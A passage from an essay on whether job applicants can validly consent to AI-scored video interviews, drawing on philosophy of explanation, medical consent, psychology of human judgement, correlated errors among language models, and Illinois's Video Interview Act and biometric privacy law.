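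There are limits to how open such consent can be. Pistilli and Trevelin describe a voice actor who lets a company use her recordings for audiobooks. A model trained on them could also imitate her giving financial advice, endorsing a politician or delivering hate speech. The tissue donor doesn't know which study will use her sample, but she knows it will be medical research, while the actor's voice could be used for almost anything. A job applicant's situation is closer to the donor's. She can't predict how the model will respond to her answers, but she knows the result will be a score for a particular job, provided the employer doesn't reuse it for something else.

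A bet is the simplest example. A gambler who puts $10 on red at a roulette table doesn't know where the ball will land, and neither does the casino. He knows the odds and the payout, and that seems to be enough for him to consent to the bet.

An employer might try to treat its applicants like the gambler by publishing the odds. Suppose it reports, accurately, that 20% of applicants pass. Half of them naturally give long answers and half give short ones. The model favours length, so 35% of the first group pass and only 5% of the second:

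½ × 35% + ½ × 5% = 20%

An applicant who gives short answers would overestimate her chances fourfold if she relied on the published figure. An applicant's chances depend on what she is like and what she does, and the criteria determine how. The general odds do apply to the gambler, because nothing about him changes where the ball lands.

Drugs also work better for some patients than others, and researchers often report results by age or sex. Employers could publish pass rates by group too, but only for features that someone has thought to examine. An unwritten criterion may rely on a feature that nobody has thought to examine.

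### Criteria that people can act on

The main reason to doubt that criteria are like drug mechanisms is that knowing the criteria can help a person meet them. An applicant who learned that a model gives higher scores for specific examples could spend the evening preparing some, but a patient who learned exactly how lithium works usually could not make it work better.

Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* bases that right on what she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to represent their interests to decision-makers, adjust their behaviour to the rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes or unfairness. One of her examples is IMPACT, a model Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers. Teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to explain why. Their colleague Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify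 using a measure it couldn't explain.

Vredenburgh also discusses a hiring case. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs he was qualified for, and every employer turned him down. The applications all included personality tests, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about 18 months earlier, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh asks what would have happened to an applicant whose father wasn't a lawyer. Knowing his score gave Behm a clue that something was wrong, but to contest a decision, most people would also need to know what the employer thought the test showed and why it considered that relevant to the job.

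Her argument supports premise 2 less than it first seems to. She applies the right to institutions that people can't realistically avoid and that have serious power over their lives. She does not claim that employers owe explanations for most hiring decisions, and she thinks a single job application has lower stakes than a credit decision. When people compete for benefits from an institution, she thinks fairness may require only that applicants understand the criteria about equally well. Equal ignorance might meet that requirement, at least until some applicants learn more about the criteria by hiring a coach.

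The explanations she asks for are also fairly general: a high-level description of the rules, the reasons for them, and advice on what tends to produce the desired results. She also wants free experts to help people use that advice. Much of the advice would be about the world rather than the model. An applicant might learn, for instance, what makes people good at call-centre work. That would help if the model rewarded the same things, but not if it mostly rewarded length.

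Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, argues that people need to know what affects a decision. He imagines GOV-1, a system that selects candidates for all government jobs. It is fair, it chooses better than any team of humans or rival software, people trust it, and anyone can ask for a second decision by other means. But no one can tell how it weighs the answers on its questionnaire. A student who wants to work for the government doesn't know whether to aim for high grades or join an exchange programme, or whether she was wrong to leave the student union to take an extra maths course. Vaassen argues that GOV-1 undermines her autonomy, even though it makes excellent decisions, because it keeps her from knowing how she could pursue her own goal.

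He doesn't think she needs to know everything. If a Twitter handle without numerals improved the chances of a very specific kind of applicant by 0.02% and had no effect on anyone else, knowing that would be useless to her. She needs to know the patterns that hold across many situations, such as a rule that almost nobody gets in without a degree.

Vaassen's distinction helps with a difficulty in the original argument, which depends on criteria that are coarse enough for applicants to care about but too fine for anyone to supply. His robust patterns are coarse enough for applicants to care about. He is cautiously hopeful that researchers can find them by changing a system's inputs and recording how its outputs change, without fully understanding how it works. If they can, the criteria that matter most to applicants are also the ones employers are most likely to be able to state.

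Disclosure can also come too late. The student needed to know about the exchange programme two years before she saw any consent form. Telling her on the day of the assessment would meet the disclosure requirement but would not help her plan. Her complaint about GOV-1 is strong, but it would be just as strong if nobody had asked for her consent.

Knowing the criteria can help a person decide whether to be assessed and also help her do well. If an assessment takes three weeks to prepare for, what it rewards will affect whether an applicant thinks it is worth starting. If she can choose between a model and a recruiter, she will want to know which is likely to treat her better. But most of what Vredenburgh and Vaassen say supports the wider interest in knowing how to do well.

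Other philosophers doubt that even the wider interest creates a general right. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that such a right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted. Cordasco and Véliz (2026, *Journal of Business Ethics*) focus on decisions where the right criteria must be discovered and can't be fixed in advance. An explanation that helps people advocate for themselves must be true and one they can check. Cordasco and Véliz argue that requiring both makes these open-ended decisions less accurate, whether a human or an AI system is deciding. They still think organisations sometimes owe people detailed explanations, for reasons of legality, fairness or trust.

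Hiring for adaptability is plausibly open-ended in their sense. An employer that used only criteria it could write down and defend might have to rely on cruder ones, such as years of experience. Applicants would know how they were being judged, but some of the best would lose out. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends partly on how much more accurate the learned evaluator is, and a vendor's claim that hiring is too complex to explain shouldn't settle the question.

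### The same dispute in medicine

Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, describes a man with prostate cancer whose doctor recommends surgery over monitoring. She explains the operation and its risks, including incontinence, but doesn't mention that she used an AI system's analysis of his records to reach her recommendation. Cohen thinks that under US law the doctor would generally not be liable for leaving this out. The answer might differ if the patient asked about AI, if the system was especially opaque or had an outsized role in the decision, or if the hospital was using it to cut costs, though he thinks liability is uncertain even then.

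Bjerring and Busch, who are concerned with good medical practice, reach a stricter conclusion. They imagine a patient, Mary, whose doctor uses a highly accurate neural network that puts her risk of an aggressive breast cancer at 92%. In a second version, the network ranks removing both breasts well above the hormonal treatment she would prefer. Her doctor can describe the side effects of each option but can't tell her why one is so much more likely to work. Bjerring and Busch argue that Mary can't make a properly informed decision because she lacks an explanation that would matter greatly to her.

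Bjerring and Busch also reply to London that even when no one knows how a drug works, a doctor can usually say who took part in the trials, how researchers tested the drug and how large the effect was. A neural network, they say, might base its advice on a jumble of education, coffee consumption, hair colour and holidays in Italy that makes no sense to anybody, though they admit that their examples are extreme. But a hospital can supply much of the same information about a network as about a drug, including which patients researchers tested it on, how often it was right and whether it did worse for some groups. It can't supply an intelligible reason for Mary's own result, but with lithium a doctor often can't do that either.

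Mary hears the model's advice before she decides whether to have surgery. If she finds a 92% risk from an unexplained source unconvincing, she can refuse the operation or ask for another opinion. A job applicant, by contrast, consents before the model has produced anything, and someone else then makes the decision. She can't discount a score that seems wrong unless the employer gives her the chance. Because Cohen's and Bjerring and Busch's patients can still reject the result, the case for telling people about criteria in advance may be stronger in hiring than in medicine, even though far less is usually at stake in hiring.

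Some sceptics of medical AI nevertheless deny that clinicians have a duty to tell patients they use it. In his doctoral thesis, *Data over dialogue*, Hatherley (2023) argued that machine learning is likely to damage trust, empathy and communication between clinicians and patients. Yet in a later article in the Journal of Medical Ethics, he rejected four arguments for a duty to disclose, including the argument that the use of these systems is a material fact. He worried that disclosure could harm patients by giving hospitals and companies a way to escape responsibility when they use a system badly. An employer could try to use a consent form in the same way.

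*Machine Learning Applications in Healthcare and the Role of Informed Consent*, by contrast, excuses doctors who for now don't tell patients about the models they use, but recommends preparing for a future in which doctors ask for consent. Explaining a model takes time away from talking about the illness, and many doctors don't understand the models well enough to answer questions. An employer has a weaker excuse, since it can write one notice and show it to 10,000 applicants.

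### Consenting to the procedure instead

A person consents to the criteria if she agrees to be judged by particular standards that she knows. She consents to the procedure if she agrees to be judged by a process that someone has described to her, without knowing its exact standards. The argument against learned evaluators shows, at most, that people can't give the first kind of consent. The cases of London's patients and the tissue donors suggest that the second kind can be valid.

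A person can know what they are being judged on without knowing who or what is judging them, and vice versa. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, where software may classify a patient's X-ray before any clinician has looked at it. Patients know what the test is for, but according to the paper, nobody tells them that software has made the judgement, how often it is wrong, or how to get a person to check it. A job applicant who had read the model's criteria but thought a recruiter was applying them would be in a similar position.

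A winemaker who enters a blind tasting consents to a procedure. She knows who the judges are and that they will taste from unmarked glasses. She doesn't know what they will like, and she has no grounds to complain about that if she loses. But she can infer from the procedure that price and reputation can't count, since the judges can't see the labels. If an organiser tells the judges which wines come from famous vineyards, the tasting is no longer the one she agreed to.

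Employers can offer applicants this kind of assurance. If a model receives only a transcript, a smile or an expensive-looking room can't raise the score, and an applicant can know this without knowing anything about the model's weights. But the assurance has to be accurate. If the speech recognition software makes more mistakes with some accents, an applicant's accent can still affect her score, even though the model never receives the sound of her voice.

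A lottery has no criteria to know. Parents who enter a draw for places at a popular school can understand everything relevant to their chances if they know how many children are competing for how many places, and that the draw is random. If officials quietly favoured children who lived nearby, the parents could object, even if distance was a sensible way to allocate places, because they had agreed only to a draw without criteria. An employer can't defend its model by comparing it to a lottery without implying that the scores are random.

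The secret exam syllabus is a harder case. A university warns students before they enrol that the final exam will cover topics it refuses to name, and they enrol anyway. It would be odd to deny that they consented, since the university was open about everything except the topics, and it told them it was withholding those. Their consent means they can't complain that the university tricked them, but they still seem to have a legitimate complaint that it treated them unreasonably. The exam is supposed to reward study, and the examiners have a list of topics they could easily share.

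If the examiners never wrote a syllabus, and a model trained on 30 years of marked exam papers does the grading, the university has no list to give students. But students could work out a good deal of what earns credit by studying the old papers and their marks. If the university kept those papers secret, its students would have much the same complaint as before.

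## Human judges who cannot state their criteria

Loren Larsen's defence of HireVue, that human recruiters are black boxes too, raises a serious objection to the argument against learned evaluators, called the parity objection. People agree to be judged by interviewers, audition panels and journal referees, none of whom can say exactly what their judgments depend on. If nobody can validly consent to criteria that the judge can't state, all of those consents are invalid. If they are valid, unwritten criteria don't make consent invalid, and the argument against learned evaluators fails.

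Some of the usual examples don't fit the question of consent well. We can learn little about consent from juries, because a criminal defendant stands trial whether she agrees to it or not. Job interviews aren't ideal either, since a manager may not need an applicant's consent to form an opinion of her.

Peer review is a better case. An author who sends an unpublished paper to a journal lets strangers read work she could have kept private. She knows that one referee may care most about sample size and another about how well she writes. It would be strange to call her permission invalid because neither referee could list their standards. A critic who did so would have to say the same about many ordinary judgements of skill.

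### What judges report and what moves them

The objection depends on the factual claim that human judges can't state their criteria. In one test of this claim, researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have had an effect. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) used this and other experiments to argue that people explain their judgements by naming a plausible cause, not by observing their own thinking.

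Another of the experiments, which Nisbett ran with Nancy Bellows, is closer to hiring. Women read a long file on someone applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts: whether the applicant was described as attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers rated her on four qualities and then reported how each fact had affected their ratings. The researchers measured the real effects by comparing ratings made with and without each fact, so they could compare those effects with the readers' reports.

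For intelligence, the readers' reports matched the real effects closely, with a correlation of 0.94. The correlation was only 0.11 for flexibility (which is similar to what HireVue calls adaptability), 0.14 for sympathy, and −0.31 for how much readers liked the applicant. A separate group, who never saw the file and only guessed how such facts would affect them, did about as well as the readers on every judgement. The readers seem to have had no special knowledge of what had influenced their judgements.

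The evidence has limits. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, although they admitted that their own predictions about what would matter were no better than their subjects' reports. Each correlation in the hiring experiment compares only five averages, and because each reader judged a single file, the experiment could not show what had influenced any particular reader. Other psychologists later criticised the statistical tests, reanalysed the data and found clear evidence that readers had some access to their own reasons.

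A method called policy capturing avoids the single-file problem by having one judge rate many cases. Suppose a manager rates 60 invented applicants, each described by years of experience, exam grades and a test score. A regression then finds the weights that best reproduce her ratings:

rating ≈ w₁ × experience + w₂ × grades + w₃ × test score

The manager also divides 100 points among the three facts to show how much she thinks each one counted. She might say 40, 30 and 30, while the regression, once the weights are on a common scale, gives 75, 20 and 5. These numbers are invented, but studies of this kind have commonly found that judges rely on a few facts and overstate the weight they give to minor ones. The regression can mislead too. If the more experienced applicants also have better grades, it can't cleanly separate the two, and a weighted sum will miss a rule such as "grades matter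 only for people with no experience".

HireVue's regression also fits weights to people's ratings, but the 768 numbers it weights have no names. A researcher who captures a manager's policy chooses named facts, so anyone can read the weights as a list of criteria. So it may be possible to state a manager's criteria even if nobody has written them down, and an outsider with a regression may state them better than she can. This doesn't defeat the parity objection, because almost nobody runs such a study before an interview, and applicants consent anyway.

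The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave a more flattering account of judges who can't explain themselves. He held that "we can know more than we can tell", a phrase Nisbett and Wilson quote, and he called such knowledge tacit. You can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to describe the features you recognised, and an experienced interviewer may recognise a good answer in the same way. But the shoppers couldn't say what had moved them either, and they had no tacit knowledge of stockings. We have to look at a judge's results to find out whether her unstated criteria amount to skill.

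### Whether machines should meet a higher standard

Philosophers have mostly debated this as a question of transparency, and only indirectly as one of consent. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argued that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. If Mary stays at home on a Saturday night, we are satisfied to hear that she is saving for a house, and we don't ask about her neurons. In the same way, they think, an explanation of an algorithm's decision should usually tell people how the algorithm weighed different factors, or what would have changed the result. They give the example of a car insurer that tells a driver she would have qualified for the cheapest tier if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night.

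Zerilli and colleagues do not support an employer that raises the parity objection and tells applicants nothing because managers' reasons are unreliable anyway. They support a right to an explanation of automated decisions, and they think the standard should rise with the stakes, whoever is deciding. They also accept that regulators could hold machines to a higher standard than people if machines became far more accurate and less discriminatory. In later work, Zerilli added that an explanation has to track the system's behaviour, and that some cases require a deeper one.

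Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend the double standard. Their main example is the Lion Air crash that killed 189 people on a Boeing 737 Max. An explanation of the kind Zerilli and colleagues recommend could say that the plane's control system "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down. But that leaves out the important fact that the design relied heavily on one sensor, which had failed. Engineers can inspect and change a design, but not a pilot's brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that people are more responsible for what their algorithms do than for what other people do, and should by default hold the algorithms to a higher standard.

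This is convincing as an argument about what designers owe, but it doesn't carry over easily to consent. Passengers board planes without knowing how many sensors the control system uses. Those on the Lion Air flight were owed a safer plane, and describing the control system more fully on their tickets would not have been an adequate substitute. Similarly, a company that can test its scoring model but doesn't may wrong applicants, whatever they agreed to.

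Günther and Kasirzadeh's other argument is about models that nobody can describe in terms of beliefs and reasons. An image classifier might rely on a quantity such as x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅, where each x is the colour of a pixel. This quantity may help the model find dogs, but it doesn't correspond to any idea people have. Someone could offer an approximate translation, but nobody could check it without independent access to what the quantity means. If interview models are like this, the argument supports premise 3, the claim that nobody can state the criteria accurately, but it leaves open whether an applicant needs them stated.

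In *AI and the expert*, Ross (2022) thinks both sides compare opaque systems to the wrong human. According to Ross, an opaque system is more like a specialist whose reasoning a layperson couldn't follow than an ordinary person explaining a choice. Patients reasonably trust doctors they don't understand, because licensing boards check doctors' competence and can bar them from practice, and because doctors who trained independently tend to reach the same conclusions. Ross suggests that similar institutions could make it ethical to rely on opaque AI, but only if no transparent process would work equally well and the developers can't explain the model in the time available. Ross acknowledges that these conditions rule out many systems already in use.

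Interview scoring might be one of them. In the study by Liff and colleagues, HireVue's scores tracked job performance less closely than human raters' scores usually do in structured interviews. The model can score thousands of answers quickly, which Ross would count as an advantage, though perhaps not for an employer with 30 applicants. The comparison with a patient is also awkward, because in hiring the employer relies on the expert, but the applicant is examined.

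### Whether a human judge is more predictable

Defenders of a higher standard for machines can argue that an applicant roughly knows what a human judge will care about, because both grew up with similar standards. The hiring experiment supports this only in part. People who had never seen the file predicted what would affect ratings of intelligence almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.98, but they did no better than the readers on flexibility, sympathy and liking. It seems that an applicant can predict a stranger's judgement where their culture has a settled idea of what counts, and hardly at all elsewhere.

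Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people object to opaque algorithms partly because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide. If so, an applicant who agrees to an ordinary interview may overestimate how well she knows the standards. Someone who has read an honest notice that nobody knows exactly what the model rewards is better informed in that respect.

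Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* contains a better version of the point about predictability. Hill argues that human minds evolved slowly and in similar conditions, so their hidden workings are fairly uniform, and we have long experience of what they produce. Models develop quickly, from different data and with different goals. Hill expects people to go on being racist in predictable ways, but worries that AI will be racist in new and better-hidden ways. The argument is brief and includes no measurements. Still, it only requires applicants to predict the range of things that might affect a manager's verdict, not the verdict itself. An applicant may not know that a manager dislikes people who talk fast, but she knows that managers have dislikes of that sort.

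This difference affects consent because it changes the scope of what a person permits. Someone judged by a human can use common experience to fill in much of what the notice leaves out, but someone judged by a model may have no such experience to draw on. An employer can provide some of the missing information by saying what the model receives and which features the employer has tested. A model that nobody has tested for the effects of dialect or disability leaves a gap that an ordinary manager's quirks don't, even though neither the model nor the manager could write out their criteria.

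### Whether it helps to question a judge

An applicant can ask a manager why she was turned down, and the manager can reconsider, but the manager's answer may not give the real reason. Nisbett and Wilson describe experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, who found that people were less likely to help someone in distress when other witnesses were present. Latané and Darley asked their subjects about this "every way we knew how", and the subjects kept denying that the others had influenced them. Zerilli and colleagues point out that part of a trial judge's reasoning also often escapes review, because appeal judges are reluctant to overturn the trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible.

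On this point a model has an advantage, because an engineer can keep changing an answer and scoring it again, while a manager would remember the earlier versions. (A language model's own stated reasons may be no more reliable than a person's, but the engineer doesn't need them.)

Reconsideration is more valuable than explanation here. A manager who learns that she confused two applicants can correct the mistake herself, while a model's mistake stands until someone notices it and runs the model again. Reconsideration matters a great deal for fairness, but it happens after the decision, so it can't supply anything the applicant lacked when she consented. It affects her consent only if the employer promised it, because a second look by a person is then part of the procedure she agreed to.

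A live interviewer gives an applicant some information before the interview ends. If the interviewer looks bored by a long answer, the applicant can cut it short or decide that she doesn't want the job. HireVue's recorded interview offers no such clues, but neither does one that a recruiter watches a week later, so this is an objection to recording interviews rather than to learned evaluators.

### The same judge at every employer

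Suppose a manager rejects everyone who makes puns. An applicant who loves puns can still apply elsewhere. The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that a single arbitrary rejection doesn't usually wrong her, because an employer has no duty to her to pursue its own interests efficiently. They think this changes when many employers use the same system, or different systems trained on the same data, because the same arbitrary criterion then shuts her out of a large part of the job market. Harm on that scale needs a justification, which an arbitrary criterion can't provide. The objection holds even if the system treats men and women, or different races, equally on average.

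Buying models from different vendors may not help much. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong options would have produced a match a third of the time. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided, even when the models came from different companies.

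Kim and colleagues then had 20 models rate real CVs and simulated a market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of the applicants. If 20 firms chose independently and at random, the share of applicants with no interview would be:

0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.3%

When each of the 20 firms in the simulation picked a language model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If all the firms had used one identical ranking, 75% would have got none. The 20% figure is not in itself evidence of a shared quirk, because every firm was filling the same job and sensible recruiters would also agree about many weak applicants.

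Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) partly separated the two in *Monocultural Biases*. They gave ten models a job advert and two invented candidates across 76 occupations, and varied one candidate's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, sex or age. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. Post-training raised the share of candidates rejected by every model from 5.6% to 17.3%. Most of the new agreement was probably about relevant things such as skills and degree subjects. But post-training also made the models 3.6% less likely to call back older candidates, a shift seen in eight of the ten. After post-training, the share rejected by every model ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups.

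Human employers discriminate too, but less uniformly. Bone and colleagues cite a large field experiment in which employers were 2.1% less likely to call back Black applicants than white ones, with wide variation between employers. An applicant rejected by one prejudiced employer therefore has a fair chance of meeting a less prejudiced one. The findings complicate Hill's picture of AI as diverse and human judgement as uniform. They also weaken Ross's suggestion that agreement among independent models could show that they are trustworthy, because models from different companies can agree when they share a mistake.

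Zerilli and colleagues doubt that scale is unique to machines, since a supreme court's ruling binds a whole country. They would demand more transparency from any judge with that much reach. Kim and colleagues note a theoretical argument that applicants can benefit on average when employers rank them the same way, because firms hire about as many people as before and applicants with several offers can choose between them. The people at the bottom of the shared ranking are worse off.

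Applicants rejected by several employers that use the same model have a complaint that is mainly about fairness. They would have it even if they had understood every criterion and agreed to each assessment, because no single employer asked them to accept rejection by all the others. Employers can also disclose that the model is shared, and they can't claim not to know, since the vendor knows whether it uses the same model for other clients. An applicant whom that model has already marked down twice might then prefer to have a recruiter rate her answers.

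## What Illinois requires employers to tell applicants

Two laws mainly determine what employers in Illinois have to tell applicants. The Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act has required notice, an explanation and consent since January 2020. An amendment to the state's Human Rights Act has required notice for a much wider range of decisions since January 2026. An employer can probably comply with both without knowing what its scoring model rewards. Employers also don't have to tell applicants whether other companies use the same model.

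### The Video Interview Act

The Act applies to employers that ask people to record video interviews for jobs based in Illinois and use artificial intelligence to analyse the recordings. In the text that the Illinois General Assembly passed in 2019, an employer has three duties before it asks for a recording:

1. It must notify the applicant that it may use AI to analyse her interview and consider her fitness for the job.
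2. It must explain to her "how the artificial intelligence works" and tell her the "general types of characteristics" on which the program judges people.
3. It must obtain her consent "to be evaluated by the artificial intelligence program as described in the information provided".

If an applicant doesn't consent, the employer may not use AI to evaluate her. It may share her video only with people whose expertise or technology it needs to assess her. If she asks, it must delete the video within 30 days and tell anyone else who has a copy to do the same, including any backups.

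The notice takes one sentence, but the explanation is harder to write. In 2019 the law firm Alston & Bird doubted that employers could explain "how" the AI works in much detail, because they probably wouldn't know the details of the algorithm and the vendor might not know all of them either. The firm expected explanations to cover what the software does rather than how it does it. This doubt comes close to premise 3, that nobody can state the criteria accurately, although the firm raised it only as a practical difficulty.

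Even a technical explanation can leave out the criteria. An employer using HireVue could truthfully describe the transcription software, the 768 numbers and the regression that weights them. An applicant reading this would know how the system works technically, but not whether she should give longer answers.

The phrase "general types of characteristics" has at least two readings. It could mean qualities of the applicant, such as adaptability, so the employer would only have to name the qualities it assesses. Or it could mean features of the recording, such as the applicant's words or tone of voice, so the employer would have to say what material the model uses. An applicant would benefit from knowing both, but neither is a list of criteria. A demanding judge might hold that an employer that knew its model scored long answers higher had to mention length, but the word "general" makes that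 hard to support.

The Act doesn't define artificial intelligence. Alston & Bird thought it would cover software that scored an applicant's tone, face and choice of words, but were less sure about software that only transcribed the interview or cut it down to the main moments. An employer would have a weak argument that HireVue's scoring model analyses a text and not a video, since the text comes from the video, and HireVue asks for consent anyway. But the Act doesn't apply if an applicant types her answers instead of recording them, even if the employer scores them with the same regression.

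The Act has no penalty either. The law firm Hunton pointed out in *Illinois Seeks to Impose Restrictions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* that the text provides for neither enforcement by a regulator nor damages. An applicant who never received an explanation would need another legal basis for a claim.

If an applicant refuses, the employer can't use AI to evaluate them, but the Act doesn't require it to interview them another way or even to keep considering them.

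### How the bill changed

State representative Jaime Andrade Jr. introduced a stricter bill, which the Illinois General Assembly changed in five main ways before it became law.

| Provision | As introduced | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | In writing, that AI may analyse the applicant's facial expressions | In any form, that AI may analyse her video interview |
| Explanation | An information sheet on how the AI works and "what characteristics" it uses | Information on how the AI works and the "general types of characteristics" it uses |
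| Consent | Written, to evaluation consistent with the information sheet | In any form, to evaluation "as described in the information provided" |
| Sharing | Only with people whose expertise is necessary | Also with people whose technology is necessary |
| Deletion | Within 30 days of the end of hiring, without a request | Within 30 days of the applicant's request |

The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text, the version the House first passed, still had the stricter wording. The changes came between that vote and the House's unanimous approval of the final bill on 29 May 2019.

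Some of the changes were sensible. HireVue dropped facial analysis in March 2020, so a law that required notice only about facial expressions would have been out of date within three months. Letting employers share videos with people whose technology they need makes it clear that employers can send the videos to a vendor. But the new deletion rule favours employers, because an applicant's video stays on their servers if she doesn't know about the rule or forgets to ask.

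The change from "what characteristics" to "general types of characteristics" matters most for the consent argument. Read literally, the original wording required employers to disclose information that, according to premise 3, nobody has. If premise 3 is true, an employer using a learned evaluator could not have complied, and the bill would effectively have banned such models. A court might have avoided that result by reading "characteristics" loosely. The problem hardly arises with the final wording, because an employer can name general types without knowing anything about the weights. Illinois made consent possible for employers to obtain, but only by giving up the detail that critics think consent requires.

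### Consent to an evaluation "as described"

Under the third duty, the applicant agrees to be evaluated by the program "as described in the information provided", so that information helps determine the scope of her consent, much as Dougherty's theory would predict. If the employer evaluates her in some other way, she has arguably not authorised it.

An employer that uses HireVue's AI-scored interviews can accurately tell applicants that a model will score only the words they use. But according to HireVue's *AI Readiness Guide* for employers, a different product, AI Interviewer, can score applicants' English from features of speech such as fluency and pronunciation. An employer that added this scoring without updating its notice would be judging applicants in a way they hadn't agreed to, even if they had all ticked the consent box.

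A description can also be wrong without anyone changing the product. According to the guide, HireVue's interview models don't consider accent or dialect, because they score only text. A transcript does leave out the sound of an accent, but it keeps a dialect's words and grammar. A speaker from the American South, for example, might say that she "might could" finish a project early. If the model scored that sentence lower than one with "might be able to", an employer that had copied the claim about dialect into its notice would have described the evaluation incorrectly. The employer could check by swapping such phrases and scoring the answers again.

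This reading of the Act is plausible but not certain. The ban on AI evaluation without consent covers applicants who have not consented "to the use of artificial intelligence analysis", with no mention of a description. An employer with a faulty notice could argue that it had not broken the ban because its applicants had consented to AI analysis. It would still have to explain how it had met the third duty, which concerns consent to the evaluation described. Andrade's original wording was clearer because it required the evaluation to be consistent with the information sheet.

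Even on the reading most favourable to applicants, the clause protects them from inaccurate descriptions but not from vague ones. A notice saying that software "assesses job-related qualities in your answers" is true of almost any interview model. An employer that tests its model and tells applicants what it found is more likely to say something inaccurate. The Act also requires employers to explain how the AI works, which should lead them to say more, but it sets no minimum level of detail, so a cautious lawyer would probably advise them to say little.

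Specific descriptions of what a model rewards also go out of date. HireVue updates its models about once a year, though not while a group of applicants is competing for the same jobs, so a description that was accurate for one year's applicants could be wrong for the next year's. A notice that names only adaptability and teamwork would not need revision.

### Fingerprints and face scans

Illinois has an older consent law that employers and other companies can fully comply with. Before a private company collects data such as a fingerprint or face scan, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires it to tell the person in writing that it is collecting or storing the data, for what specific purpose, and for how long it will collect, store and use it. The company must also receive a written release (Illinois General Assembly, *740 ILCS 14/15*).

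The ACLU of Illinois, which led the campaign for the law, gives a simple example in *Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA)*. A bank's phone app stores a customer's fingerprint for six months to make logging in easier. The bank can state all of this in one sentence because it decided what to collect, why, and how long to keep it. Nobody decided most of a learned evaluator's criteria, so an employer that wanted to write them down would first have to discover them.

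A similar 2020 Maryland law lets an employer use facial recognition to create a template of an applicant's face during a job interview if she signs a waiver with her name, the date, her consent and a statement that she has read it.

The biometric law and the Video Interview Act differ a little less than they seem to. The bank's customer doesn't know which ridges of her fingerprint the software compares, or how close a match has to be. The biometric law doesn't require the bank to tell her, and few people would think this makes her consent defective. Her form can be complete without explaining how the software decides whether she is who she claims to be, because it covers only the collection and use of her data. If an employer scanned applicants' faces "to assess suitability for the job" and kept the scans for a year, it could state the purpose and the period on a form and still have no idea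 what raised an applicant's score. The biometric law therefore shows that legislators can write a demanding consent rule when they choose facts that a company controls, but it doesn't show that people must know the criteria.

Illinois's biometric law is also much easier to enforce than its Video Interview Act. In Rosenbach v. Six Flags, the Illinois Supreme Court held in 2019 that people can sue over a violation of their rights under the biometric law without showing any further harm. HireVue has faced a class action under that law. The law firm Paul Hastings reported that the plaintiff wanted to represent "thousands" of people whose biometrics HireVue's interview software had allegedly captured in Illinois. An applicant can therefore seek damages if a company scans her face in violation of the biometric law, but the Video Interview Act provides none if the company misdescribes how it scored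 her answers.

### HireVue's consent statement

Kevin Parker, then HireVue's chief executive, welcomed the bill while it awaited the governor's signature. In *The Artificial Intelligence Video Interviewing Act*, Parker (2019) told customers that the bill would mean "very little, if any, change", because HireVue had always required applicants' consent and had already prepared for European data protection law. Three months later, EPIC complained to the Federal Trade Commission that applicants had no opportunity to opt out. Both could be right, because a company can require consent before every interview without offering an alternative to applicants who refuse, and the Illinois Act allows this.

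Two months after the Act took effect, HireVue announced a more detailed welcome screen and a second screen explaining what the interview would involve, whether AI would evaluate the answers and how the employer would use the results (Parker, 2020, *New Standards in Support of Transparency*).

The current consent statement covers six topics, including the model, its part in the hiring decision, and how HireVue monitors fairness and corrects problems. It also tells applicants that opting out won't exclude them from the hiring process.

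HireVue's *AI scored ranked recommendations*, a help page for recruiters, describes the consent process. An applicant follows a link in an email, logs in and reaches a page with two options, "Yes, I consent" and "I do not consent". After the interview, the recruiter sees either the model's score or, if the applicant declined, the label "Unable to score".

HireVue also uses that label when an answer is too short to score, or when it estimates that the transcript is less than 70% accurate. A recruiter who read only the label couldn't tell an applicant who had declined AI scoring from one who had barely spoken. By default, the system lists unscored applicants first, followed by the others from highest score to lowest. The recruiter can change that order.

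HireVue's process appears to meet most of the Act's requirements. It gives notice, explains how the AI works and asks for consent in a way that leaves a record. It probably also covers the general types of characteristics the AI uses to evaluate applicants, if it names the competencies when explaining how the model evaluates answers. HireVue also offers an opt-out, which the Act doesn't require.

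It is less clear that the timing complies. The Act requires all three steps before the employer asks applicants to submit video interviews, but on HireVue's system the consent page comes after the email inviting them to record one. An employer could reply that the Act also refers several times to steps "before the interview", and the consent page meets that description. The employer could avoid the question by giving the explanation and asking for consent in the job advert or the invitation.

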